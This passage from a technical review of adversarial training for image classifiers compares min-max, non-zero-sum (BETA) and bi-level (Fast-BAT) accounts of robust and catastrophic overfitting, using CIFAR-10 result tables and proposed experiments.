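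But friendly training at 8/255 lost robustness under AutoAttack in all six of Pang and colleagues' paired comparisons. If closeness to the maximum were unimportant, weakening the attack should sometimes have helped. The regularization reading is also hard to refute unless its supporters say what the attack regularizes, because almost any training method that works could count as a regularizer.

Researchers could test whether the min-max view explains the benefit of a shorter step by comparing the losses that steps of 7/255 and 8/255 reach on the same weights throughout training. If the shorter step reaches the higher loss, it helps because it is the better maximizer. If it reaches a lower loss and still trains a more robust network, the benefit comes from something else. Existing measurements slightly support the second outcome. Before the collapse in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run,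 the full FGSM step reached nearly the same loss as PGD, which left a shorter step little room to reach a higher loss.

### Different objectives for attacker and defender

A third interpretation, from *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023), is that the objective is at fault. The defender cares about classification errors, but gradient descent cannot minimize them directly, so trainers substitute cross-entropy, which is an upper bound on the error when suitably scaled. This substitution is sound for the defender, because lowering an upper bound limits the error, but not for the attacker, because raising the bound does not guarantee an error.

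Suppose there are ten classes and the attack can reach two outputs. The first output gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one other class 0.09 and the remaining eight 0.10 each. The network still classifies the input correctly, and the cross-entropy is 2.21. The second gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51. The network now misclassifies the input, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy exactly would choose the first output and miss the misclassification.

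Robey and colleagues have the attacker maximize the margin by which a wrong class j beats the correct class y, which is the difference between their output scores:

> maximize f_j(x + δ) − f_y(x + δ) over all δ in the ball and all wrong classes j

A perturbation in the ball can cause an error if the largest margin is positive, but not if it is negative. The attacker maximizes this margin, while the defender still minimizes cross-entropy at the perturbation the attacker finds, so the game is no longer zero-sum. The BETA attack runs one search for each wrong class and keeps the best result. CIFAR-10 requires nine searches, so training with ten-step BETA needs about eight times as many forward and backward passes as training with PGD-10.

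The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Each pair gives the accuracy at the best checkpoint and at the end of training.

| Training | Clean | PGD-40 | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 83.71% / 83.21% | 45.91% / 39.45% | 44.36% / 42.62% |
| TRADES, ten steps | 81.64% / 81.42% | 47.76% / 42.92% | 43.34% / 41.33% |
| BETA, ten steps | 85.37% / 85.30% | 45.22% / 45.00% | 44.32% / 44.12% |
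| BETA, twenty steps | 82.11% / 81.72% | 49.20% / 48.70% | 45.27% / 45.25% |

BETA training showed almost no robust overfitting, and Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting comes from training on the wrong objective. At the best checkpoint, though, networks trained with PGD-10 and ten-step BETA were equally robust under APGD. The measured amount of overfitting also depends on the test attack, since PGD training lost 6.5 points of accuracy by the end under PGD-40 but only 1.7 under APGD. Oddly, the final network was more accurate under APGD, which is supposed to be the stronger attack. The missing guarantee doesn't by itself explain robust overfitting, because in Rice and colleagues' experiments robustness kept improving on the training images and fell only on the test images.

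This reading does not explain catastrophic overfitting either. Its argument applies equally to one-step and ten-step attacks, and GradAlign prevents collapse without changing the attacker's objective.

Training on two classes would test whether the objective causes robust overfitting. With two classes, cross-entropy is log(1 + e^m), where m is the wrong class's margin. This increases with m, so the same perturbation maximizes both objectives and the flaw disappears. If the objective is the cause, PGD training on two CIFAR-10 classes should not overfit, and BETA should have no advantage. Neither of the other readings implies that the number of classes matters in this way.

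### The bi-level account

*Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) also separates the two objectives. It treats adversarial training as a bi-level problem, in which an outer problem depends on the solution of an inner one and each can have its own objective. The paper shows that random-start FGSM exactly solves a simplified inner problem. That problem replaces the loss around the random start z with a linear function whose slopes are only the signs of the gradient, and adds a penalty on the distance from z.

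They argue that using the signs of the gradient makes guarantees unlikely, so they use the gradient itself. The perturbation then varies smoothly with the weights wherever a pixel stays inside its range, and the attack term is no longer zero. Their method, Fast-BAT, adds an approximation of that term to the update. The method assumes that the loss has no curvature in the input, which they consider reasonable because ReLU networks are piecewise linear.

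The table gives their CIFAR-10 results with an 18-layer network, averaged over ten runs with early stopping:

| Training | 8/255, clean | 8/255, AutoAttack | 16/255, clean | 16/255, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | 82.39% | 41.87% | 44.15% | 12.49% |
| GradAlign | 79.71% | 43.24% | 58.29% | 17.97% |
| PGD-2 | 81.97% | 41.73% | 68.04% | 15.40% |
| Fast-BAT | 79.97% | 45.19% | 68.16% | 18.79% |

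Fast-BAT was the most robust method at both perturbation budgets and took 61 seconds per epoch, compared with 23 for random-start FGSM and 75 for GradAlign. The PGD-2 baseline is probably weak. It reached 44.62% robust accuracy under PGD-50-10 at 8/255, about the same as Andriushchenko and Flammarion's PGD-2 with badly sized steps and nearly four points below their best PGD-2. Fast-BAT reached 48.83% on the same test.

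Fast-BAT's extra term works like a regularizer, although Zhang and colleagues present the method as free of explicit regularization. If the attack's objective is the negative of the training loss, their formula for the term is the gradient, with respect to the weights, of half the squared length of the input gradient, counted over the pixels that have not reached the edge of their range. Their settings give this penalty a weight of 0.1 relative to the training loss. The bi-level explanation therefore overlaps with the regularization explanation.

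Fast-BAT's attack term also rewards the network for weakening the attack, since the term lowers the loss by changing the perturbation. Plain FGSM training has no such reward, yet it is less stable than Fast-BAT. This is further evidence against the idea that networks collapse because training rewards them for weakening the attack.

N-FGSM uses the sign of the gradient, so its attack term is zero and the bi-level account doesn't explain why it avoids collapse at 16/255. Robey and colleagues add that the formulation is not strictly bi-level, because the inner problem depends on the random start as well as the weights. An informative experiment would keep Fast-BAT's attack and compare updates with no added term, with the attack term, and with an ordinary penalty on the length of the input gradient at the clean image. If the last two do equally well, the benefit comes from smoothing and does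 not depend on anticipating the attack.

### A problem small enough to solve exactly

Most of these tests are indirect because nobody can compute the true maximum for a large network at every update. When inputs have only two dimensions, though, a 200-by-200 grid covers the ball finely enough to find the worst perturbation almost exactly. Researchers could train identical networks on a three-class problem of this kind, using the exact cross-entropy maximum, the exact margin maximum, PGD-10, or PGD stopped early, and then measure each network's true worst-case error on new data.

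Under the min-max view, the exact cross-entropy maximum should do at least as well as PGD-10. If adversarial training is read as regularization, an early-stopped attack could beat both. If Robey and colleagues are right, the exact margin maximum should clearly do best. Collapse may never appear with two inputs, though, because the loss has far fewer directions in which to curve than it does on an image.
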